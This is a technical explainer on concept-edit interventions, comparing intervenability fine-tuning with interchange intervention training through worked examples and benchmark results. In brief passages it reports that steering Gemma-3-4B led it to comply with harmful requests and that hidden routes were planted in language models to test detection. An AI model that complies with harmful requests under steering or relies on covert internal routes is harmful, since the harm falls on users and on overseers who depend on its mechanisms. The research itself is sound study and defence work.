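However, a weak probe can't be the whole explanation. The probe was also poor on CheXpert, with an average AUROC of 0.665 compared with 0.991 on AwA2, but predictions without edits improved there. CUB is also the smallest of the seven datasets and has 200 classes, which leaves about 59 pictures per species before the data are split. Any method that refits the head on a small part of so few images risks overfitting. The post hoc CBM, which never trains on edits, also fell visibly below the black box on CUB.

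### What the Brier scores mean

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks its inputs. In the two-number network, replacing the head sigmoid(3b) with sigmoid(b) would leave AUROC unchanged, although every probability would move towards 0.5. Laguna and colleagues report the Brier score to assess the probabilities themselves. It averages squared errors, so lower is better. On MIMIC-CXR, the score fell from 0.444 to 0.314 after tuning.

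This score has two common forms. For a yes/no target, the first is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 or 0. The second adds up the squared errors for every class. With two classes, it is exactly twice the first, because the errors for "yes" and "no" are equal in size. A model that always predicts 50% therefore scores 0.25 in the first form and 0.50 in the second.

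| Dataset | Black box | Post hoc CBM | Tuned for intervenability | Equal chance for every class, first form | Equal chance for every class, second form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.460 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.444 | 0.301 | 0.314 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| CheXpert | 0.305 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| AwA2 | 0.199 | 0.170 | 0.195 | – | 0.98 |

Laguna and colleagues do not state which form of the Brier score they use. For the photographs it must be the sum over classes, because an average over AwA2's 50 classes cannot exceed 0.04 and the reported scores are higher. On CIFAR-10 the untuned black box scored 0.920, slightly worse than the 0.90 it would have got by giving each of the ten classes a 10% chance. It ranked the classes fairly well but was far too confident.

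For the yes/no targets, neither form fits both networks' scores. The synthetic target is "yes" for half the examples, so if the model's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.695 allows a Brier score of about 0.22 at best in the first form, or 0.44 in the second. The tuned network's 0.285 is well below 0.44, so it should be in the first form. But in that form, a forecaster who is always completely certain scores its error rate, and the black box's AUROC of 0.686 corresponds to about 37% errors at a sensible cutoff. Its Brier score of 0.460 is hard to reach unless its probabilities lean heavily to one side. In the second form, 0.460 would be close to the best possible score, which doesn't fit with a model that Laguna and colleagues describe as overconfident.

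On the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, both the original and the tuned network would be worse than predicting 50% for every patient under the first form, but better under the second. The code is public, so someone could check which form it uses.

The calibration curves are better evidence that tuning helped, because they don't depend on the form of the score. They compare the predicted probabilities with how often the answer was "yes". On the synthetic data and both X-ray datasets, the tuned network's curve was closer to a perfect match than the black box's or the CBM's.

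### Training on edits or training on more data?

Unlike the original, the tuned head has trained both on edited activations and on the held-out validation set, which contains a tenth of the X-rays and a fifth of the synthetic data and of AwA2.

A simple control would separate the two effects by retraining the same head on the same validation set for the same number of epochs, but without editing the activations. None of the comparison methods does exactly this. The control corresponds to β = 0 in the weighted formula, and it takes less compute than the method itself because it skips the search for edited activations.

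The post hoc CBM's results come closest to the tuned network's. It fits a new head on the validation set, with the early layers frozen, and never trains on edits. Without edits, it matched the tuned network's AUROC on CheXpert (0.819) and achieved most of its gain on MIMIC-CXR (0.801 against 0.808). Its Brier scores were about the same as the tuned network's on all three yes/no datasets. So a network can get most of these improvements without training on edits. One possible reason is that the original head learned from activations for images that the early layers had already fitted closely, which would make it overconfident on new ones. Refitting the head on held-out images would correct that. This is only a guess, because the post hoc CBM also forces the prediction through the concepts, which could itself reduce overconfidence.

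Two other methods used the same extra data but showed no such gain. On MIMIC-CXR, the multitask network scored 0.785 and the appended-concepts network 0.773, both below the original 0.789. But multitask training also changes the early layers, so it has many more weights to overfit with. For the appended-concepts network, the test without edits sets all 13 concepts to 0.5. Training masks each concept independently half the time, so only about one training example in 8,000 has all 13 set to 0.5. With the 30 concepts in the synthetic data, it would be one in a billion. The network's poor score reflects this mismatch more than the value of the extra data.

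The evidence on the response to edits is stronger. The multitask and appended-concepts networks were trained on the same labels and still responded poorly, so extra data alone did not produce the response. There is also little reason to expect that retraining the head of the two-number network on unedited activations would move its weight from b to a while the two activations are equally informative.

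Laguna and colleagues reported no results for β below 1, so it is unclear whether β = 0.5 would avoid the accuracy losses on CUB and CIFAR-10 while keeping most of the edits' effect on predictions.

### What later studies add

No independent group seems to have replicated these experiments. The closest follow-up, from the same laboratory, includes the control that these experiments lacked, but for bottleneck models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their add-on module both with and without edits on the same bird photographs. They then corrected concepts one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the accuracy curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

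The original CBM scored 0.9551. Adding the module without training on edits raised the score to 0.9680, and training it on edits raised it to 0.9704. The second gain is reliable, since the standard deviations were at most 0.0003, but it is less than a fifth of the first. Accuracy without edits hardly changed. A CBM's head already depends on the concepts, so training on edits had less to fix than it would in a black box that ignores them. The study therefore gives little indication of how much this training alone would improve a black box.

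Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that, because the original model stays intact, switching off the module restores exactly the old predictions. This could matter in a hospital where a regulator has already approved the model.

*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) instead edits a black box through a concept bottleneck model that approximates it. It also reports how accuracy changes on the classes the edit did not target. The same check would be useful for tuned heads, because the average AUROC over 200 bird species can stay high despite a large loss on a few of them.

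### Training terms that protect ordinary behaviour

A similar problem occurs in language models, which researchers often steer by adding a vector to the activations, for instance to make a model refuse more requests. The vector can damage the model's other abilities. Several steering methods therefore include a term for the behaviour researchers want to keep, which the β = 1 loss lacks.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) introduces KL-then-steer, which fine-tunes a model before users steer it. During training, the method adds random steering vectors and penalises the KL divergence between the steered model's output and the original model's output. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The paper acknowledges that the penalty could, in theory, also remove the effect the user wants from steering. The method leaves a fraction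 of the training batches unsteered, which helps the model keep its abilities when nobody steers it, but the paper describes maintaining this performance as difficult and dependent on careful settings.

Unedited batches would be easy to add to intervenability training. If a quarter of the batches were unedited, the average loss would equal the weighted formula with β = 0.75.

Alternatively, training could compare the new head with the old one. If g₀ is the original head, g the new one and μ the weight of the penalty, the loss would be:

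ℓ(g(z′), y) + μ · KL(g₀(z), g(z))

The second term needs neither concept labels nor correct answers, so a hospital could compute it on all its unlabelled X-rays instead of a few thousand annotated ones. It also takes little compute to calculate exactly for a classifier, which outputs a single set of probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar penalty when choosing how to steer, but has to approximate it because the exact penalty is an average over all the texts that the steered model might write.

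But a penalty for departing from the old head also preserves the old head's mistakes. In the two-number network, the example's edited activations are (1, −0.5). Another input with the concept present might produce the same activations without any edit, and the original head would wrongly give it a probability of 0.18. Because the activations are identical, the new head must return the same prediction in both cases. The first term of the loss pushes that prediction towards 1, and the penalty pulls it back towards 0.18. Training on unedited batches with correct answers avoids this conflict, because the right prediction is 1 in both cases.

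A more recent method, *STR* (2026), trains a replacement for one block of a language model with three goals: steering should change the target behaviour, it should leave other behaviour intact, and the model should act as before without steering. Existing steering methods then work on the frozen replacement. In one test, when Gemma-3-4B was steered towards a target behaviour, it complied with 42% of harmful requests from datasets not used in training. With the replacement, this fell to 14%, and steering still controlled the target effectively. This shows that a network can learn to respond to one kind of edit while becoming less sensitive to its side effects. Both figures were measured during steering, so they don't show how well the model preserves its original behaviour without it.

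Another option is to leave the model alone and improve the edit. *OPIUM* (2026) freezes the language model and optimises only the steering vector, comparing activations at a later layer. The new vector is optimised to reproduce the original vector's effect on one set of prompts and to match the unsteered model on another. Because the model is frozen, its predictions without steering can't change. A similar search for concept edits could take account of what happens after the edited layer, and in the two-number network it might move b. Like a better probe, though, it would not help if the head doesn't use the concept.

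## How does interchange intervention training put a concept in a known place?

Fine-tuning for intervenability leaves a concept where the network already stores it and trains the head to respond to edits that change the probe's output. Interchange intervention training (IIT), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, instead begins with the developer choosing the neurons that will represent the concept. Training then adjusts the network until copying those neurons' activations from one input to another has the same effect as changing the concept. A causal model defines what that effect should be.

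### Causal models and alignments

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. In the example Geiger and colleagues use, the model computes the logical AND of two true-or-false inputs, X₁ and X₂. The intermediate variables V₁ and V₂ take their values from X₁ and X₂, respectively, and the output is true only if V₁ and V₂ are both true.

A neural network fits the same definition, with neurons as the variables and weighted sums as the rules, so we can use the same notation for both. GetVals(M, input, V) is the value that variable V takes when model M processes the input. M with V ← v is the same model with V fixed at v, regardless of the value its rule would compute.

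An alignment, written Π, assigns each intermediate variable V its own set of neurons, Π(V). These sets don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues use images made of four handwritten digits in a grid. They divide an early layer into quadrants and align each digit's label with the quadrant in the same position as that digit.

With IIT, the developer fixes the alignment between concepts and parts of the network before training. Other methods look for an alignment in a network that is already trained. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searches a language model for the location that behaves most like a given variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns a rotation of the activations, so that a variable can occupy a direction spread over many neurons.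 Both leave the network's weights unchanged, so they can find a concept that the network already uses but can't train it to use a new one.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, called the base and the source. We run the model on the source and record the value of V. Then we run it on the base with V fixed at the recorded value, and look at the output:

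IntInv(M, base, source, V) = GetVals(M with V ← GetVals(M, source, V), base, output)

In the causal model for AND, replacing V₁ in the base (F, T) with its value from the source (T, F) makes the output true, even though each input on its own gives false. V₁ is now true, and V₂ was already true in the base. If the base and source were reversed, both variables would be false, so the order of the pair matters.

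We can do the same swap in the network by copying the activations of Π(V₁). If C is the causal model and N the network, C is a causal abstraction of N for the variable V when:

IntInv(C, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))) for every base b and source s

Here κ translates the network's output into the causal model's terms, for instance by picking the class with the highest probability. When the equation holds, the causal model correctly predicts what the network will do after any swap of V. If the causal model has other intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues substitute those variables' rules into the output rule, so the equation tests one variable at a time. For V₁ in the AND model, the output rule becomes "V₁ and X₂".

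Few trained networks satisfy the equation for every pair. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which it holds. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary accuracy is the special case where the base and source are always the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so the measure just compares the two models' normal outputs.

### A network that computes AND for the wrong reason

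Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network that has two hidden neurons, the first aligned with V₁ and the second with V₂. With true as 1 and false as 0, the first neuron computes 0.45·X₁ + 0.05·X₂ and the second computes 0.05·X₁ + 0.5·X₂. The network adds the two activations, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Answer |
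|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are right. One test of the swaps uses (T, T) as the base and (T, F) as the source, and swaps V₁. Both inputs have X₁ true, so the causal model's output stays true. In the network, the first neuron's activation drops from 0.50 to 0.45 while the second stays at 0.55. The score is 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0, which is not above zero, so the answer flips to "false".

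The cause is the two small weights of 0.05, which give each neuron a little of the other neuron's input. The main weights add up to 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1. For the input (T, T), the small weights add 0.05 to each neuron and raise the total to 1.05. A swap can remove one or both of these contributions.

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 swaps. Six fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Four of the six score exactly zero, like the one above, and the other two score −0.05.

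That percentage overstates how well the network does, because the correct output is "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Of the eight swaps that should give "true", this network gets two right, and in both, the base and source are the same input.

This is a reason to look at which swaps fail as well as how many. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* focused on pairs where the swap changes the output. The AND example has eight such pairs, and the network gets four right. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the swap results to divide the inputs into a region where the causal model describes the network well and one where it does not.

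### The training loss

IIT turns this test into a training objective. For one variable V, the loss is:

sum over all b and s of Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Loss can be cross-entropy or another measure of how far the network's output is from the causal model's. The translation κ is missing because cross-entropy works directly on the network's raw output scores. With several variables, each one gets its own loss. In outline, training runs as follows:

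```
for each sampled pair (b, s):
    v      = GetVals(C, s, V)
    target = GetVals(C with V ← v, b, output)
    h      = GetVals(N, s, Π(V))
    output = GetVals(N with Π(V) ← h, b, output)
    adjust all weights of N to reduce Loss(target, output)
```

The causal model has nothing to learn. It only works out what the network should have answered.

In the AND example, one update is enough. Geiger and colleagues publish the weights before and after it. The change matches one step of gradient descent on base (F, T) and source (T, F), swapping V₁, with a logistic loss and a step size of 0.1. After the swap, the first neuron has the source's activation, 0.45, and the second keeps the base's, 0.50. The score is −0.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4875 for "true". The target is 1, so the error is 0.5125, and multiplying it by the step size gives about 0.051. The bias and the two main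 weights each rise by this amount, to −0.9488, 0.5012 and 0.5512. The output weights, which were both 1, rise to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The small weights stay at 0.05 because their inputs were both zero.

The six failed swaps produce only three different pairs of activations, because copying V₁ from one input into another gives the same pair as copying V₂ from the second input into the first. The table shows those three pairs, plus the ordinary input (T, T).

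| First neuron from | Second neuron from | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | (T, T) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (T, F) | (T, T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (T, T) | (F, T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (T, F) | (F, T) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

All four scores are now positive, as they should be. Every swap that should give "false" still does, so interchange intervention accuracy rises to 100%, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs are unchanged. The small weights remain, but the network can now reach the threshold without them.

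### Why the lower layers get two updates

Ordinary training sends the error back through one run of the network. In IIT, the output depends on two runs, one on the source and one on the base, and the same lower-layer weights took part in both. Let h(s) be the aligned activations, computed from the source, and r(b) all the other activations in that layer, computed from the base. If θ stands for the weights below the swap, the chain rule gives:

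dLoss/dθ = (∂Loss/∂h) · (∂h(s)/∂θ) + (∂Loss/∂r) · (∂r(b)/∂θ)

Weights above the swap receive a single update, as usual, because the network uses them only once to produce the output.

The AND network shows the two routes. The first neuron's main weight changed because X₁ was true in the source, and the second neuron's changed because X₂ was true in the base. The network is too small to show the double update, since no weight below the swap feeds both neurons.

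The source route trains the lower layers to write the concept into the chosen neurons, since the output can follow the source's concept only if those neurons carry it. Copying the source activations as fixed numbers would remove this route. When the two inputs have different values for the concept, the target follows the source, so any trace of the base's value elsewhere in the layer pushes the output away from the target. Training through the base route therefore weakens such traces or teaches the later layers to ignore them. In *pyvene*, a software library for this kind of experiment (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), training with swaps takes one extra line of code, which switches on gradients for the model's own weights.

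### What zero loss proves

If the loss is exactly zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network for the variable trained. The proof that Geiger and colleagues give needs three assumptions:

1. The loss for a pair is never negative.
2. The loss for a pair is zero only if the network's output, translated by κ, equals the causal model's output.
3. The sum covers every ordered pair of possible inputs.

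A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each number is zero, so by the first assumption, the loss is zero for every pair. By the second, the two outputs then match for every pair in the sum. By the third, the sum includes every combination of base and source, so the outputs match for all of them, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

A network can pass every swap without reaching zero loss. After its update, the AND network passes all 32 swaps, but in the last row of the table it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.53, which is a loss of 0.63. The definition requires only that the answer be right, whereas the loss also depends on its probability. A network with finite weights can't reach zero cross-entropy, because that would require a probability of exactly 1. But a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on every pair is enough to make every answer right,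 because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this, since a few pairs could still have wrong answers.

The third assumption is much harder to meet. The AND network has 16 pairs, so we can check them all. The Boston chest X-ray dataset has 2.9 billion, and the proof also covers X-rays not yet taken. For a task on pairs of sentences, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion pairs. They sampled 50,000 bases with 20 sources each, or one pair in 250,000, and aimed for half of those swaps to change the output. Zero loss on such a sample would prove the abstraction for the sampled pairs, but as with any trained network, it might not generalise to others.

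Training two variables separately also doesn't show that both can change at once. A network could keep spare copies of V₁ and V₂ outside the aligned neurons and give a random answer whenever both variables disagree with their copies. It would pass every single-swap test, because a single swap changes only one variable. To rule it out, we have to take V₁ from one source and V₂ from another. *Causal Abstraction* counts the combinations of inputs this takes for a puzzle about four shapes, which has 81 possible inputs. Single swaps need 81², or 6,561, combinations, while double swaps need 81³, or 531,441. Changing both variables at once matters for concept edits because a doctor may well want to correct two findings on the same X-ray.

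IIT also leaves a gap because it never swaps neurons outside the alignment. One of these neurons could add a number to the output while another subtracts the same number. No swap used in training would reveal this, but replacing only one of the two would change the prediction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that in small transformers trained with IIT, some parts outside the intended mechanism affected the output far more than they should. They add a strictness loss, which trains the network to keep giving the correct answer for the base input when an unaligned part is swapped. This suits their goal of building networks whose whole mechanism is known. It would suit a medical classifier less well, because the concept list is rarely complete and the unaligned neurons have to carry whatever it leaves out.

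### When the variable is only a label

IIT can use a concept like fluid in an X-ray, even though no one can write down a rule that finds fluid in an image, because the causal model doesn't have to compute the variable from pixels. For the grid of digits, Geiger and colleagues had the causal model look up each digit's label in a table. A hospital could do the same with its annotated X-rays, where V is the label "fluid" or "no fluid".

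The causal model also needs a rule for the output. If the target is "any abnormal finding", a reasonable rule is that the image is abnormal when at least one finding is present. If the base is healthy and the source shows fluid, the correct output after swapping the fluid neurons is "abnormal". If the base has a fracture and the source has no fluid, the correct output is still "abnormal".

Many targets have no such rule. For these, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses a third input. Its data are restaurant reviews in which people have labelled the food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown. Suppose the base review praises the food and we want to know what would happen if the food had been bad. The third input is a version of the base that a person has rewritten to criticise the food, with the rest unchanged.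 If no such version exists, another review with the same labels for everything except food can be used instead. An existing classifier's output on this third review becomes the target. The network being trained is not given the third review. It runs on the base, with its food activations copied from a different review that criticises the food, so those activations are its only evidence that the food was bad.

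The choice of source affects what information the food neurons carry. If sources always agreed with the base about service, the food neurons could also carry information about service without raising the loss. Ideally, the source matches the changed version of the base on food and differs from it on everything else. Wu and colleagues recommend this but don't require it when they sample sources.

To set a concept at test time, a user chooses the value she wants, takes any training input with that label, runs the network on it, and copies the aligned activations into the run on her own input. For example, a doctor who sees fluid would use the stored X-ray of another patient who had it. The software could save the activations for a few examples of each value, so that the doctor only has to click on "fluid".

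If the causal abstraction holds, it makes no difference which example with the same label she uses, because the causal model's output depends on the label alone. She can check this with ten X-rays that show fluid. If they lead to clearly different predictions for the same patient, the aligned neurons carry something besides the label, such as the amount of fluid or the age of the person X-rayed.

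### Swapped activations and probe-edited activations

A probe-guided edit searches for new activations and may produce ones that the network would never compute for any input. A swap copies activations that the network computed for a real input, so there is no search and no λ to set. The copied activations also have a clear meaning under the theory in *Causal Abstraction*, where the activations of the aligned neurons represent the variable's value on the input that produced them. Many probe edits will create activations that no input produces, and these don't represent any value under the theory.

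However, the combination can be unnatural even when both parts are real. For example, no input to the AND network produces the activations (0.45, 0.50). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r. One input can produce the activations (r, 0) and another (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41r from the centre. With enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

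Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but the new activations can also trigger a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use, so that a swap gives the right answer by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden routes in four language models and tested whether distance from natural activations would reveal them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", distance did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, because successful interventions that relied on a planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones. This casts doubt on the distance term in probe-guided editing, since staying close to the original activations may not keep the network on its usual route.

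In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successful interventions that relied on individual neurons outside their normal range, but these models had not been trained on swaps. When they optimised where to intervene in a model with planted routes, most successful interventions on the pronoun task went through the routes that showed up in individual neurons. IIT optimises the weights themselves, so it could in principle create a route that only swapped activations use.

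Fine-tuning for intervenability takes the input's own label as the correct answer, so it can't train on edits that are false for the input. IIT can, because its causal model gives the correct output even after a swap that adds fluid to a healthy lung. But someone has to supply the rule, or rewritten examples, and a wrong rule will train the network to respond wrongly.

This difference changes what the head learns. Recall the two-number network, where the probe reads a, the head uses b, and both normally indicate whether the concept is present. Suppose the correct answer is whether the concept is present, half the inputs contain it, and we align it with a. In a swap, a comes from the source and b from the base, so b matches the target only half the time, by chance. If a = 1 and b = −1, the original head, sigmoid(3b), returns 0.05 when the target is 1. Training on swaps raises the weight on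 a and drives the weight on b towards zero. Training on edits towards the truth leaves some weight on b, as in the earlier example, because b still agrees with the correct answer for most inputs.

A head that uses only a will make mistakes wherever a is wrong. Laguna and colleagues freeze everything before the cut, so a stays as it was, while IIT trains the layers on both sides. When an image with the concept present has a = −0.5 and serves as a source, the target is 1 and the update pushes a upwards. This may correct the activation that the head now depends on, but without freezing, the activations are no longer guaranteed to stay unchanged.

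IIT doesn't need a probe for training or for the edit, because the alignment already specifies which neurons to replace. A probe would also be a poor way to choose those neurons. In the *pyvene* experiments, a linear probe could classify names as typically male or female with 100% accuracy from almost every part of Pythia-6.9B, but swapping activations changed the predicted pronoun in far fewer places.

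A user may still want a probe to see what the network computes for a concept before deciding whether to change it. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both test a version of IIT that trains the network together with a small classifier on the aligned neurons. This classifier reads the same neurons that the user will replace, whereas an ordinary probe can draw on any activation in the layer.

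## What has interchange intervention training achieved, and what does it require?

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three artificial tasks, which use images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences. In all three, swapping the aligned neurons had the intended effect more often after IIT than after ordinary training, and accuracy on difficult new inputs usually rose too. A short program can compute the correct answer in each task, so the causal model is exactly right and its variables can be labeled automatically, neither of which would be true in a hospital.

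Interchange intervention training (IIT) has been compared with two other ways of using the same causal model. Multitask training attaches a small linear classifier, or probe, to each group of aligned neurons and trains it together with the network. Data augmentation copies part of one input into another, instead of copying activations as IIT does, and uses the causal model to label the result.

### A digit that points to another digit

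The image task, MNIST-PVR, uses grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training set leaves out every grid with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test checks whether the network can handle these digits in positions where it has never seen them.

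| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy, training grids | Interchange accuracy, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multitask | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multitask | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The ordinary network, a standard ResNet18 image model, got 99% of the training grids right and none of the test grids. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the network had probably learned which digits never appear in each position. IIT raised test accuracy to 93.93% and kept training accuracy above 99%, so more reliable swaps did not make ordinary predictions worse.

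This result depends on typed swaps. An ordinary swap copies the activations for the top-right digit of one grid into the top-right position of another. Since both grids come from the training set, that position never receives a 2. But all four digit variables take values from 0 to 9, so Geiger and colleagues treat them as the same type and also copy activations between positions. A 2 from the bottom left of one grid can then replace the top-right digit of another, and the causal model supplies the new answer. Without typed swaps, the network passed 99.47% of swaps between training grids but only 16.88% between test grids, so measuring interchange accuracy on training grids alone would have missed the failure.

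Typed swaps give the network activations for the combinations missing from its training set. Data augmentation supplies these combinations as pixels, by pasting a digit from one grid into any position in another, and it reached 90.90%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from supplying the missing combinations. Using activations instead of pixels added about three percentage points, or five with the multitask loss.

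The ordinary network scored 88.80% on training grids, but a network whose answer never changed would pass about 63% of ordinary swaps if pairs are random and digits evenly spread. This is partly because two of the four digits in any grid are neither the pointer nor the answer, so replacing them should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's high score to its convolutions, which keep information close to its place in the image.

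### Commands in a grid world

In ReaSCAN, the network receives a map of a grid and a command that describes an object by its size, color and shape. It must output the sequence of actions that takes an agent to the object. The causal model finds the object, computes its horizontal and vertical distances from the agent, and outputs the actions. Geiger and colleagues aligned size, color and shape with 25 activations each at the command's noun. They aligned each of the two distances with half of the 100 activations from which the network starts generating its actions.

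Four tests used cases absent from training. The first used commands about yellow squares, after training that included yellow circles and red squares. The second used commands about small cylinders, after training that included large cylinders and small squares. The third put the target southwest of the agent, and the fourth required 11 to 13 actions, while the training examples needed at most 10. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence of actions was right. Each cell below gives accuracy without swaps, then interchange accuracy, averaged over three runs.

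| Training method | New color | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 / 44.3 | 41.7 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 0.3 |
| Multitask | 76.9 / 68.4 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.2 |
| IIT | 74.1 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 |
| IIT and multitask | 80.4 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 | 14.7 / 11.8 | 25.8 / 8.5 |

IIT alone helped most with new sizes, where multitask training raised interchange accuracy but not accuracy without swaps. For new colors, IIT and multitask training did about equally well, given how much the runs varied. Even the best network failed on 85% of commands in the direction test and 74% in the length test, and it passed only about one swap in ten.

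In principle, swaps can create the missing cases here too. If the target is to the northwest, replacing the vertical distance with one from a grid where the target is to the south gives a southwestern target. The poor results suggest that a network does not always learn the right answers, even when the causal model can supply them.

### Right answers without the intended structure

The third task, MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences are artificial and describe, for example, bakers who do or don't eat stale bread. The causal model first works out the relation between the two verb phrases (for instance, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread"). It then combines that relation with the rest of the sentences, such as a "not", to get the answer. In earlier work, BERT reached about 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

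Geiger and colleagues aligned the verb-phrase relation with BERT's activations at the first sentence's verb. With IIT at layer 6 or later, both accuracy and interchange accuracy were close to 100%. Data augmentation, which replaced verb phrases in the text, also gave nearly perfect accuracy but very low interchange accuracy. So a network can answer almost every question correctly without storing the concept where the developer intended.

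The augmented network may still have computed the relation somewhere else, since interchange accuracy tests only one location. This could explain why augmentation gave an interchange accuracy of 92% on the digit grids, because convolutions tend to keep each digit's information above that digit, whereas BERT can store a relation between phrases at any word. Either way, replacing the activations at the verb doesn't edit the concept correctly.

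### Training a probe at the same time

Multitask training on the digit grids taught the classifiers to identify each digit from its own quadrant, and this training also updated the network. Yet the network's interchange accuracy on test grids was 20.50%, compared with 20.60% after ordinary training. This is consistent with Laguna and colleagues' finding that networks responded weakly to edits after multitask fine-tuning.

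A joint probe can still help. In ReaSCAN it raised interchange accuracy for new colors from 44% to 68%, and adding it to IIT gave the best results on the digit grids and on all four ReaSCAN tests. This may be because the probe directly trains the chosen neurons to represent the concept, while the swaps train the later layers to use that representation.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models that report on themselves. The researchers fine-tuned models to read a text and then state, for example, how active one of their own neurons had been at a certain word. The reports correlated strongly with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with another value, the reports often didn't change to match. For neurons in late layers, at words well before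 the question, the reports did no better than chance. The models had learned to infer the value from other information that correlated with it.

To fix this, Tang and colleagues also set the neuron to a random value and trained the model to report that value. They kept the ordinary reporting loss and added a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions. This differs from IIT, which uses activations from another input instead of random numbers. After this training, the reports followed the replaced values much better, and the ordinary reports stayed as accurate or improved slightly. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

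Fine-tuning had to change some of the model's processing of the text before the report. In one version, the researchers kept that processing unchanged and let fine-tuning affect only what came afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning then produced reports that followed replaced values no better than chance, even for early layers. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that freeze everything before the edited activations, although the task here was to report a value, not to use it in a prediction.

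### Writing letters into a language model

The clearest example of IIT making edits useful comes from spelling. Most language models split text into word pieces and give each piece one vector, so they have no separate representation of the letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used IIT to add such a representation to T5-small, a small pretrained language model. Of the 512 activations in each word piece's vector, they reserved 16 for each of up to 16 letters and left the other 256 for everything else.

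In the string-reversal task, the causal model has one variable per letter and outputs the letters in reverse. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", copying the "d" over the "c" should change the answer from "cba" to "dba". This is a typed swap, because a "d" should have the same representation wherever it appears.

| Task | Ordinary training, familiar word pieces | IIT, familiar word pieces | Ordinary training, new word pieces | IIT, new word pieces |
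|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 49.3% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 28.0% |
| Converting units | 86.8% | 95.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Unscrambling a word | 97.8% | 99.0% | 2.9% | 72.6% |
| Correcting a single word | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.2% | 63.9% |

IIT improved accuracy on all four tasks with familiar word pieces, without any edits, but its results on new word pieces depend on concept edits. Suppose the model has to reverse "stressed" but never saw that word piece in training. The software gives it familiar word pieces instead, then overwrites their letter activations with the average activations for "s", "t", "r" and so on, taken from 2,000 training examples. The model then completes the task from the edited activations. The ordinary model has no letter activations to overwrite, so it receives the unfamiliar word piece itself. Comparing the two models therefore measures the combined effect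 of training and editing.

A doctor could set "fluid" in the same way, using activations averaged over many X-rays instead of those from one patient. The average should depend less on the other features of any single image.

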